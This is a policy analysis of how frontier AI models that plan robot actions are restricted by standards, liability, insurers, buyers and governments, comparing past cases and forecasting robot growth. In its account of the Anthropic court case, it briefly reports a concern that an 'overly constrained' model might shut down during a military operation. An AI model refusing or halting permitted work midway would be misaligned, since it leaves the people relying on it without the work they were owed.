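Certifiers usually test a robot against published standards. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its rules on emergency stops, protective fences and how hard a robot may press on a person don't depend on which model chose the movement.

Humanoids need further rules because switching off the motors can make them fall. A humanoid holding a tray of glasses may have to put it down and kneel before its motors can be switched off safely. ISO has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance.

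Alt and colleagues criticise existing standards for equating safety with preventing forceful collisions. A robot could gently hand a knife to a toddler without exceeding any force limit. They also note that most work involving contact currently needs fences or similar equipment. A maker that wants certification can therefore put its robot behind a fence, where the standards are easiest to meet, and use any model.

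The table compares these rules with measures in China and the United States.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | The machine, with outside assessment for some learned safety functions |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, with machinery removed from their direct scope | How companies build and supervise certain AI systems |
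| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | The machine and its workplace |
| ISO 25785-1 | Still in preparation at the start of 2026 | The machine, including how it handles a loss of balance |
| Chinese humanoid standards | A government-backed committee published a framework in early 2026 | Mainly the machine, though the framework also covers models and data |
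| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Which models companies may offer to the public |
| US workplace safety law | In force, with no federal standard specific to robots | Hazards to employees |
| Pennsylvania's law on delivery robots | Passed in 2020 | The machine, with limits on weight and speed |
| American Security Robotics Act | Introduced in the US Congress in 2026 | Which countries' robots federal agencies may buy |

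China's generative AI measures are the clearest case of a government controlling access to models themselves. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion, a company has to register it with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The regulator could refuse a model that talks to visitors through a robot. But the rule mainly covers what the model says, and it doesn't apply to a factory that uses a model internally.

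Limits on Chinese robots restrict machines by their origin. If US agencies couldn't buy a Unitree humanoid, they could still buy an American one with a more capable model. By removing the cheapest competitor, such limits might even get frontier models connected to American robots sooner.

The frontier-model laws of California and New York concern how developers manage severe risks and don't require permission to connect a model to a robot. In most of the United States, a firm can install a humanoid in a private workplace without asking a regulator first, though inspectors can act if the robot endangers employees.

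### Courts and insurers

Courts normally act after someone has been hurt, but the prospect of damages can make companies cautious beforehand. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person could sue the developer of a defective planner as well as the robot's maker. Google's "at your own risk" clause binds its customer, but under the directive a contract can't remove an injured person's rights.

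The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A robot maker that builds a model released this way into its product remains liable for the whole robot, but the volunteers who published the model are not liable. So liability puts more pressure on companies that sell models than on people who give them away.

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding how it applies to AI. Google's attempt to have the Gavalas suit dismissed is part of that dispute. A robot that breaks someone's arm is an easier case than a chatbot that persuades someone to do something, because the robot is certainly a product. It is harder to determine whether the maker, the developer or the owner caused the accident. A small company with few assets may ignore the risk of liability, since it couldn't pay a large judgment anyway.

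Insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it. Suppose one robot in 500 seriously injures someone each year, at an average cost of $2 million. The expected cost is $2,000,000 ÷ 500 = $4,000 per robot per year, before the insurer's expenses. An owner would pay that for a model that adds $27,500 worth of work a year. The premium would cancel the benefit only if serious injuries were about seven times as common, or one a year for every 73 robots.

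These injury figures are invented, and insurers don't have good ones either. Few humanoids have worked near the public, and a new model can change the risk immediately. An insurer could therefore cover only a named version of a model and require notice before anyone replaces it. This would restrict the model directly, which most machine laws don't do.

Some insurers are already limiting their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. It isn't clear whether these clauses would apply to a robot's movements as well as to text and images. In China, however, large insurers began selling policies designed for humanoid robots in 2025. A company as large as Amazon can pay for its own accidents, so an insurer's refusal matters most to smaller operators.

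### Buyers

A buyer can reject a model for any reason, without having to prove that it is dangerous. In Germany, employees have some of this power too, through works councils that represent them. These councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A humanoid with cameras would normally qualify, so a council could delay its introduction or demand conditions.

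Buyers rarely use this power to reject frontier models specifically, and they may not know which model a robot runs. A maker can replace the planner in a software update months after the sale. To control which model the robot runs, a buyer would need a contract that names the model, requires consent before any replacement, and lets the robot keep doing basic work if the buyer refuses. A maker can avoid these terms by selling to someone else, unless large buyers or governments jointly insist on them.

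### A humanoid in a home for the elderly

Suppose a firm wants a frontier model to plan the actions of a humanoid robot in a home for the elderly. The robot will fetch drinks and carry laundry at first, and the firm hopes it will later help residents out of bed. The table lists the main permissions the firm would need, though the details vary by EU country and US state.

| What the firm needs | EU | United States | China |
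|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier planner | The developer can refuse | The developer can refuse | US developers don't serve mainland China, but Chinese developers can supply models |
| A robot it may legally use | The maker declares that it meets the rules, and an outside body may have to assess learned safety functions | No general approval, though a laboratory may have to test electrical safety | Certification is mostly voluntary |
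| Permission to lift residents | Medical-device rules may apply, sometimes with outside assessment | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may treat the robot as a medical device | The medical-products regulator may require registration |
| Permission to film residents | Data-protection authorities can intervene, and residents can object | Health-privacy law and state law may apply, and residents can object | Privacy law applies, and residents can object |
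| Permission to work in the home | The home's managers, care and labour inspectors, and sometimes a works council | The home's managers, the state licensing agency and workplace inspectors | The home's managers and the local civil affairs department |
| Insurance | The home's or the firm's insurer | The home's or the firm's insurer | The home's or the firm's insurer |

In the EU and the United States, Google's terms would probably rule out using ER 2 from the start, because they list healthcare as a safety-critical setting. The firm could argue that fetching drinks isn't healthcare, but that argument would fail once the robot lifted residents, because regulators commonly treat patient lifts as medical devices and Google excludes any use that falls under a medical-device regulator.

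Anthropic's policy would allow the robot if the firm met its conditions, but the one about losing the connection would be hard to meet during a lift. If the network fails while a resident is halfway out of bed, letting go is dangerous, and holding still may leave them in pain. The robot would need a local program that could finish the lift or lower the resident without the frontier model. A qualified person would also have to be available to watch and intervene, including at night, when staff are scarce and the robot would be most useful.

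European law wouldn't require separate approval of the planner if a scanner and an ordinary controller handled the safety functions. The AI Act's transparency rules would still require the firm to tell residents that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Mills notes that those rules took effect on August 2, 2026, while the high-risk duties were delayed. Cameras in bedrooms would be a bigger obstacle, because residents with dementia may not be able to consent.

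In the United States, the home's managers and its state licensing agency would have the most influence over a robot that only fetches things. Nursing homes that accept federal health funding must also keep residents' surroundings as free from accident hazards as possible. After a fall, an inspector could object to the robot under that rule but would have no reason to ask which model planned its route.

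China would be the easiest of the three places to find official support. In 2025, the government started a pilot programme for elderly-care robots. The firm would need a Chinese model, and the internet regulator might require registration if the robot offered conversation to the public. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules on emotionally interactive AI that included protections for elderly users, such as emergency contacts. The draft dealt with companionship and dependence and did not cover what a robot's arms may do.

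A determined firm could avoid most objections to the model in all three places. It could download a capable model, run it on a computer in the home, buy a programmable humanoid, and limit the robot to fetching and carrying. No developer would then see the requests, and the medical-device rules would probably not apply. The firm would still need approval from the managers and probably from an insurer. If neither asked which model the robot used, the robot could start work without anyone outside the firm having considered the choice of model.

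## Learning from cases where AI or software was kept off a machine

Companies and governments have kept AI or other software away from powerful machines and networks before. Four cases are close enough to commercial robots to compare: language models and the internet, nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, and driverless cars. The useful details in each case are who withheld what, what they gave up, how many parties had to agree, how anyone checked compliance, how long the restraint lasted, and what changed.

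### Language models and the internet

Early writers on confined AI assumed that a careful developer would isolate the system. Commercial developers did the opposite within a few years:

- In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a research version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links. Its paper acknowledged that web access could have side effects, but judged the model far too weak to exploit them.
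- On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT without web access.
- In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model and searched the web.
- On March 23, 2023, OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT browse, run code, and use services such as grocery delivery.
- In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which Claude looks at screenshots, moves the cursor and types.
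- In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which could fill in forms and place orders in a web browser.

ChatGPT had been on the market for less than four months when OpenAI announced that it would connect it to the web. Staying offline would have meant giving up a lot, because an offline chatbot can't look up yesterday's news or book a table. Each company could decide on its own whether to connect its chatbot, and users could see the decision immediately because companies advertised web access.

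OpenAI did disconnect browsing once, in July 2023, after users found that it could display paywalled articles, and restored it that September. A developer can evidently switch off a popular connection at short notice, but OpenAI did so because of copyright and for less than three months.

No major developer had promised to keep its models offline, so this case is evidence of what happens when nobody sets a rule before a connection becomes useful, which is also the situation with robots. It was reasonable to connect WebGPT on the grounds that it was too weak to do harm, but nobody agreed on how capable a model would have to be before that reasoning stopped applying.

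### Nuclear launch

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments about their own forces in 2022.

The Lima statement isn't a treaty, provides for no inspections, and covers only the decision to launch. An AI that interprets radar data, or ranks the options for a president who has ten minutes to choose, could strongly influence a launch without violating the statement. The motor-command ban has the same gap, since it allows a frontier model to plan everything a robot does.

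In December 2024, the US Congress added to its annual defence law a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A year later, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Their votes suggest that neither wants other countries to set the rules, but don't mean that either wants automatic launch.

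A nuclear state loses very little by keeping a person in charge of launch decisions. A missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, so automating the decision would save a few minutes at most, while acting on a false alarm could lead to the country's own destruction. The best-known step towards automation is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system from the 1980s, which could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, but it reportedly still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

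As far as outsiders know, the restraint has held, but they can't examine the software in a command bunker, and the joint statement is only two years old.

### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is the closest of the four cases to a named-actuator ban, because Anthropic refused to let its model control one kind of machine.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. Anthropic offered to help improve that reliability. Its restriction on weapons was therefore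 never meant to be permanent, and better test scores would weaken the case for it.

Anthropic had to trust the department to comply with the limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it, couldn't see how the department used Claude, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the department had deployed it.

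The same order gives the sequence of events. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24, he told Anthropic that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would either exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

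Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the department then made under two laws. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### How quickly other suppliers stepped in

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons among the uses it won't allow. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Decoder, a technology news site, argued that this wording is loose. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as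 they stood when it signed.

OpenAI also relies on providing its models only through the cloud, and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This is a more practical safeguard than a promise, because a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. But it is incomplete, because while the connection works, a cloud model could in principle choose a target and leave the flying to a smaller model on the drone, much as ER 2 leaves a robot's movements to a VLA. OpenAI would then depend on its monitoring software and staff to detect this.

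By May 1, 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply the department's classified networks, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The German broadcaster DW reports that the agreements allow "lawful operational use". The senator complains in the letter that the department released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the eight kept a limit like Anthropic's.

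A spokesman for the department said in February that it had no wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is right, Anthropic's limit made little practical difference to the department, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who had the authority to set it. Robot owners may react the same way to a developer that reserves the right to decide what their machines can do.

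### The courts and the United Nations

Anthropic has won one case and lost another. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and struck down the designation under one of the two laws. A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted an official saying the company was still on the list.

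On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

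Even if Anthropic won completely in court, its limit would not return to the department's contracts. Lin, whose ruling was the more favourable of the two to Anthropic, acknowledged that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

A treaty could bind the customer instead of the supplier. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The expert group had been drafting elements for a possible agreement, and it adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

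Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counts over 70 states that are ready to negotiate from that draft. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports just over 40 at the start of a week of talks in March. The UN General Assembly had asked for the draft to be completed "with a view to future negotiations" in a 2025 resolution that 156 states supported.

The group's chair left the next step to the convention's Review Conference. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists the conference for November 16 to 20, 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution.

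### Driverless cars

California lets companies put driverless cars on its roads in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permits tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, then public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

The early permits closely resembled site-and-task limits. In June 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and at up to 30 miles an hour. In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

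On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said that Cruise had withheld the dragging from its account of the crash, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Within days, Cruise stopped running its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

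Driverless taxi service kept growing after the suspension put Cruise out of business. Waymo, which kept its permits, went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024. By early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 a week in six US metropolitan areas and was aiming for a million a week by the end of the year.

### Whether regulators delayed driverless cars for years

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Arizona required very little permission, so most of those 11 years probably went to engineering.

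San Francisco is a better case for estimating how long regulators delayed Waymo. Waymo could charge for driverless rides there from August 2023, 34 months after it opened to the public in Phoenix. Some of that time went to engineering, because San Francisco has steeper and busier streets. Waymo applied for its last permit in December 2022, so the commission took about eight months to decide. The permit system as a whole therefore probably delayed Waymo by between eight months and just under three years.

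New York has resisted driverless cars for longer. State law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, and in early 2026 the governor withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City. By then, driverless cars had been carrying passengers in Phoenix for over five years.

So regulators and legislatures can delay a profitable machine for years within their own borders, particularly where the law already forbids it and they don't have to act. These delays don't stop companies from developing it elsewhere.

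A permit system like California's for driverless cars would be harder to apply to robots. A driverless car is easy to notice and identify because it uses public roads, carries a number plate, and has an empty driver's seat. California's permit also covers the software that drives the car, whereas robot law mostly concerns the machine, and most workplaces need no permit to install a robot. Robots in shops and parks are the closest equivalent to robotaxis, because a city could require a permit for them and the public would notice if one misbehaved.

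### The four cases compared

| | Language models and the internet | Nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who withheld what | Developers kept early chatbots offline, without promising to | The US and China said humans would keep the launch decision | Anthropic kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons | States kept driverless cars off roads until they had permission |
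| Gain given up | Large, because online chatbots are much more useful | A few minutes of decision time | An agreement worth up to $200 million, and billions in other business by Anthropic's account | Large, in fares that companies could not charge |
| Who had to agree | Every major developer | Each nuclear state, for its own weapons | Every capable supplier, or the department | One state agency or legislature |
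| How anyone checked | Users could see the feature | No inspections | A contract, with no view of actual use | Permits, crash reports and what people saw in the street |
| How long it held | Under four months for ChatGPT | Two years since the joint statement, as far as outsiders know | Since 2024 at Anthropic, but the department has other suppliers | Eight months to three years in San Francisco, over five years in New York |
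| What changed | Competition to make chatbots useful | Nothing publicly known | The department demanded all lawful uses | California's agencies approved each stage |

### An argument from the cases

A pessimist about keeping AI off robots could draw this argument from the cases:

1. Restraint lasts where few parties hold the technology, they give up little profit, and violations are easy to see.
2. Commercial robots meet none of these conditions.
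3. Therefore, general restraint on robots will not last.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. A house with a guard dog may be safe from burglars, but that doesn't mean every house without a dog gets burgled. For the conclusion to follow, the first premise would have to be that restraint lasts *only* where the conditions hold, and the cases don't support that stronger claim.

Even when there are few parties, the effect of one refusing depends on whether another can replace it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and nine companies, counting Anthropic, have agreed at some point to supply AI to the US Defense Department. A state that keeps a human in charge of its missiles protects itself from its own false alarms, whatever the other eight do. A supplier's refusal achieves much less if the customer can go to another supplier. If each of nine suppliers independently had an 80 per cent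 chance of refusing, the chance that all nine would refuse would be only about 13 per cent (0.8⁹).

Driverless cars contradict the condition that little profit be at stake, since companies with billions of dollars at stake waited for permits. Airliners are an even stronger counterexample. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless planes could save the industry about $35 billion a year, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that airlines could not yet show that leaving one pilot alone during the cruise would be as safe as having two.

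Nuclear states seem to have kept humans in charge of launch decisions, even though nobody outside a state can see whether it has automated them. Being able to see violations matters more when a party would gain from cheating, but it isn't enough on its own. Chatbots were connected to the internet even though everyone could see it happening.

The most useful comparison is between connecting chatbots to the internet and putting driverless cars on the road. In both cases, a few leading companies had a lot to gain and couldn't easily hide what they were doing. Chatbots were online within months, while driverless cars were delayed for years in some places. The main difference, which the original argument omits, is that car companies needed permission from an agency that didn't share their profits.

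### Whether robots meet none of the conditions

The second premise is too strong, although it is mostly right about general-purpose robots.

How many companies would have to comply depends on the rule. A full ban would need a great many, since China alone has more than 150 humanoid makers. Far fewer companies develop frontier models, and an agreement among them could keep the newest planners off robots, though not the downloadable ones.

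The profit at stake is still small. Roughly 3,000 working robots may depend on language-derived models. If a restriction cost $27,500 a year for each, as in the earlier example, the total would be about $83 million a year, less than half a per cent of the $18.7 billion that investors have put into foundation models for robots. But investors care about future sales, so they would oppose a restriction long before the lost work became expensive.

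Developers can detect only some violations. A developer that hosts the planner can check its own logs, which Anthropic couldn't do with the Defense Department. If the model runs on the robot, the developer has no such logs.

Narrower rules come closer to meeting the conditions. A ban on frontier models in an electricity grid's switching equipment would affect few operators, cost them little, and give inspectors a short list of sites to visit. The argument is therefore no reason to expect such a ban to fail.

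### How much four cases can support

The three conditions can combine in eight ways, and these cases cover only three. The internet and driverless cars share a combination but had different outcomes. Nuclear launch is the only case with few parties, little to gain and no visible violations. Autonomous weapons are the only case that, like general-purpose robots, meets none of the conditions. The prediction about robots therefore depends heavily on a single dispute. The customer in that dispute was a government, which, unlike a warehouse company, could have its supplier blacklisted as well as replace it.

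The cases also aren't a random sample. Restraint would look easier if they included blinding lasers, which countries banned in 1995 before any army had used them widely, and harder if they included the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty it had signed. The four cases also overlap, since OpenAI and Anthropic appear in two of them and the US government is a party to two.

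These cases are more useful for ruling out claims than for establishing a general law. Driverless cars show that large profits don't always end a restriction quickly. Anthropic's dispute shows that one developer can keep its own rule at great expense while its customer continues its work using other models. For robots, a general restriction that relies on developers' voluntary refusal is therefore unlikely to last. One that relies on permits could last for years in the places that adopt it, but a government would first have to create the permits.

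## Estimating how long each restriction can last

A government can introduce permits for robots, as California did for driverless cars, only while there are still few enough robots for the permits to cover. The five rules differ in how long they stay feasible. Estimating how long each will last requires signs that outsiders can use to tell when it has stopped being feasible.

### Three marks

A restriction is no longer feasible once all three of these marks hold:

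- *On sale*: a customer can buy a product that breaks the rule.
- *Costly to drop*: withdrawing the product would impose large costs on its users. "Large" here means that at least 100,000 robots in regular use would stop working or lose much of their value. At $27,500 per robot, the figure from the earlier cost calculation, users would lose $2.75 billion a year.
- *Out of one party's hands*: no single government or company could end its use.

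A company can drop a new robot within months, as Amazon did with Blue Jay. Neither wide use nor a large number of sellers would be enough on its own to make a product hard to withdraw. If one company controlled a product that many people relied on, a court could still order the company to stop. If many companies sold a product that hardly anyone used, they could agree to give it up at little cost.

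The threshold of 100,000 robots is arbitrary. It equals a tenth of Amazon's fleet, and a government would find it hard to ignore the owners of that many machines.

| Rule | On sale | Costly to drop | Out of one party's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier-model ban | Yes, if Gemini 3.5 Flash counts as frontier | No | Only if "frontier" includes the best Chinese models |
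| Motor-command ban | Only if the ban covers distances and angles | No | No |
| Site-and-task limits | Yes | No | No, because each country can set its own |
| Named-actuator ban | No known product | No | Yes for weapons, no for a national power grid |

Cost is the only mark the full ban has not yet passed. Telexistence's shop robots already run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), and AWS publishes a guide to training such models with LeRobot, a free software library from Hugging Face. But only about 3,000 working robots are plausibly connected to a language-derived model.

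One government could still do a lot to restrict frontier models. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release. It has no such power over Chinese developers, so how long the frontier-model ban can last depends on whether a model about four months behind the leader counts as frontier.

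Nobody sells a frontier model that drives a robot's joints directly, and Gemini 4 Argon's gripper commands would break the motor-command ban only if the ban were strict. Google already sells its planner, ER 2, without a list of permitted sites, which would break site-and-task limits. However, a country can impose such limits at home without waiting for anyone else.

### From 500 robots to 100,000

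The full ban's remaining life depends on how fast the number of robots grows. Amazon has given the clearest figures: its FAR-1 model runs on about 500 robots at the end of 2026, and it plans a tenfold increase in 2027. To reach 100,000, that number has to grow 200-fold. If it multiplies by *g* every year, the time required is:

Years = log 200 ÷ log *g*

With tenfold growth every year, this takes 2.3 ÷ 1 = 2.3 years, until spring 2029. But Amazon has announced only one year of tenfold growth. If it reaches 5,000 robots and then doubles the number annually, the remaining 20-fold growth takes log 20 ÷ log 2 = 4.3 years. The total is then 5.3 years, until spring 2032, and both dates are consistent with everything Amazon has said.

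| Growth of FAR-1 at Amazon | Years to 100,000 robots | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 2.3 | Spring 2029 |
| Tenfold in 2027, then threefold a year | 3.7 | Autumn 2030 |
| Tenfold in 2027, then doubling | 5.3 | Spring 2032 |
| Fivefold in 2027, then doubling | 6.3 | Spring 2033 |
| Tenfold in 2027, then 50 per cent a year | 8.4 | Spring 2035 |
| No growth in 2027, then doubling | 8.6 | Summer 2035 |

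If Amazon achieves only half of its plan for 2027, the estimated date is one year later. If growth after 2027 is 50 per cent a year instead of threefold, the date is almost five years later. The estimate therefore depends more on growth after 2027, which the plan does not cover.

Amazon may also run out of suitable robots. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (仲, 2026) reports that only a few thousand of the company's million robots are arms that can grasp goods or packages, though Amazon expected to more than double that number during 2026. If it has 5,000 arms at the end of 2026 and doubles that number every year, it would have 20,000 at the end of 2028, when tenfold growth would require 50,000 robots with FAR-1. Even if every arm ran FAR-1, Amazon wouldn't reach 100,000 such robots until spring 2031.

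The alternative is to put language models on the mobile robots. Amazon has less reason to do this, because a robot that carries shelves doesn't need to recognise individual products, and DeepFleet, which isn't a language model, already predicts the robots' traffic. The new conversational version of Proteus could give Amazon more reason. A full ban would cover every Proteus robot whose orders a language model interprets.

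Amazon's experience suggests that a model can spread slowly even through robots a company already owns. In 2024 Amazon licensed robot models from the startup Covariant, which maintained hundreds of robots at the time. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* predicted that the deal would increase that number by "several orders of magnitude", since Amazon had over 750,000 machines. Two years later, Amazon's own FAR-1 runs on about 500 robots. Covariant's models may be running on other Amazon robots, so that figure may understate how many use licensed or in-house models.

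### Forecasts of robot numbers

Other companies' robots count towards the threshold too. Starting from the 3,000 robots known worldwide, the total would pass 100,000 in 5.1 years if it doubled annually and in 3.2 years if it tripled.

Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI give the most detailed forecast of production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that makers built 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, of which makers built about 81,000 in 2025, with output doubling every ten months.

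Their main scenario supposes that robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, when makers would be producing humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year. Two things then limit growth:

- A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more in the West.
- A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gearboxes between its motors and joints. The world's present output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other machine used any.

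Denain and Rivière conclude that makers could clearly build 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build robots.

The first results are close to the trend. If shipments in the last quarter of 2026 match Counterpoint's count for the third quarter, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which means shipments are doubling roughly every seven months.

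Most of these robots wouldn't count towards the threshold. In the earlier worked example, language models controlled about 1,000 of 22,000 humanoids, or under 5 per cent. At that share, making 200,000 humanoids a year would add about 9,000 a year to the total. If the share rose to 20 per cent, it would add 40,000 a year, and humanoids alone would pass the threshold by mid-2030 even if production stopped growing.

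In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gets much larger numbers by estimating how many robots car factories could make. He multiplies 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kilograms each, divides by 80 kilograms per robot and assumes that half the capacity survives the conversion. This gives close to a billion robots a year, which Todd thinks is possible within five years if robots can truly replace human workers. Without the car factories, if production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion, or 14 years from the likely 2026 total.

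Weight is a poor measure of this capacity. A car plant has plenty of steel and presses, but it doesn't make millions of the tiny gearboxes, called reducers, that robots need. The current supply of reducers is enough for only one in 2,000 of Todd's billion robots. Todd warns that some other part might become the bottleneck. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that makers would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, but concedes that part of the reasoning is hand-waving.

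Forecasts for conventional industrial robots have been much more accurate. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expected companies to install 575,000 in 2025, up from 542,000 the year before, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026). IFR (2026) reports that installations rose by 11 per cent. That makes about 602,000, so the forecast was less than 5 per cent too low. The federation expects 619,000 in 2026, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026).

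Banks and consultancies have a worse record of forecasting the market for humanoid robots. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast from $6 billion to $38 billion, according to Robots in Life (2026). Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work* gives a range of $38 billion to over $200 billion for 2035, which puts Goldman's revised figure at the bottom. An estimate of when a restriction will end could easily be wrong by several years if it uses any of these numbers.

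Shao (2026) reports in *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’* that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics puts robots that do household chores 20 to 30 years away. Robot makers usually have a reason to be optimistic, so a cautious forecast from one deserves attention, although Agility sells to warehouses and Hurst loses nothing by being cautious about homes. Even if the wait is half that long, homes will be among the last places where robots become common, and they are where frontier planners are needed most.

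### Robots that build robots

All these forecasts would be too low if robots took over making more robots. Researchers call the result an *industrial explosion*, in which physical production grows faster and faster because the economy can manufacture its own workers.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast output could grow using US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do, that robots do all the physical work, and that output goes into making more machines. Output would then double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to people instead. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few tools for making them, but robot production would still reach tens of millions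 of units within a few years.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has developed the idea further. In its interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week. They divide the explosion into three phases: first AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce by themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

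In this account of the opening phase, the AI needs no robots. It can use headsets and screens to tell people what to build, which four of the five rules would generally allow. A restriction on actuators could therefore slow the later phases but wouldn't prevent the opening one.

Economists have challenged the speed. Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks people still do, and improve at only slowly, hold back everything else. If robots make every part of a house in a day but an inspector needs a month to approve the wiring, houses still take a month. In the fastest scenario that Jones considers, economic growth rises to 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). An economy growing at that rate doubles in 5.7 years. The post itself expects growth of at least 30 per cent, which means doubling in 2.6 years, because its author thinks automation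 will reach more tasks sooner. (Jones's figure measures the value of output and Binder's the physical quantity, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

Binder replies to this kind of objection that workers can move between tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, that would take 4.3 years.

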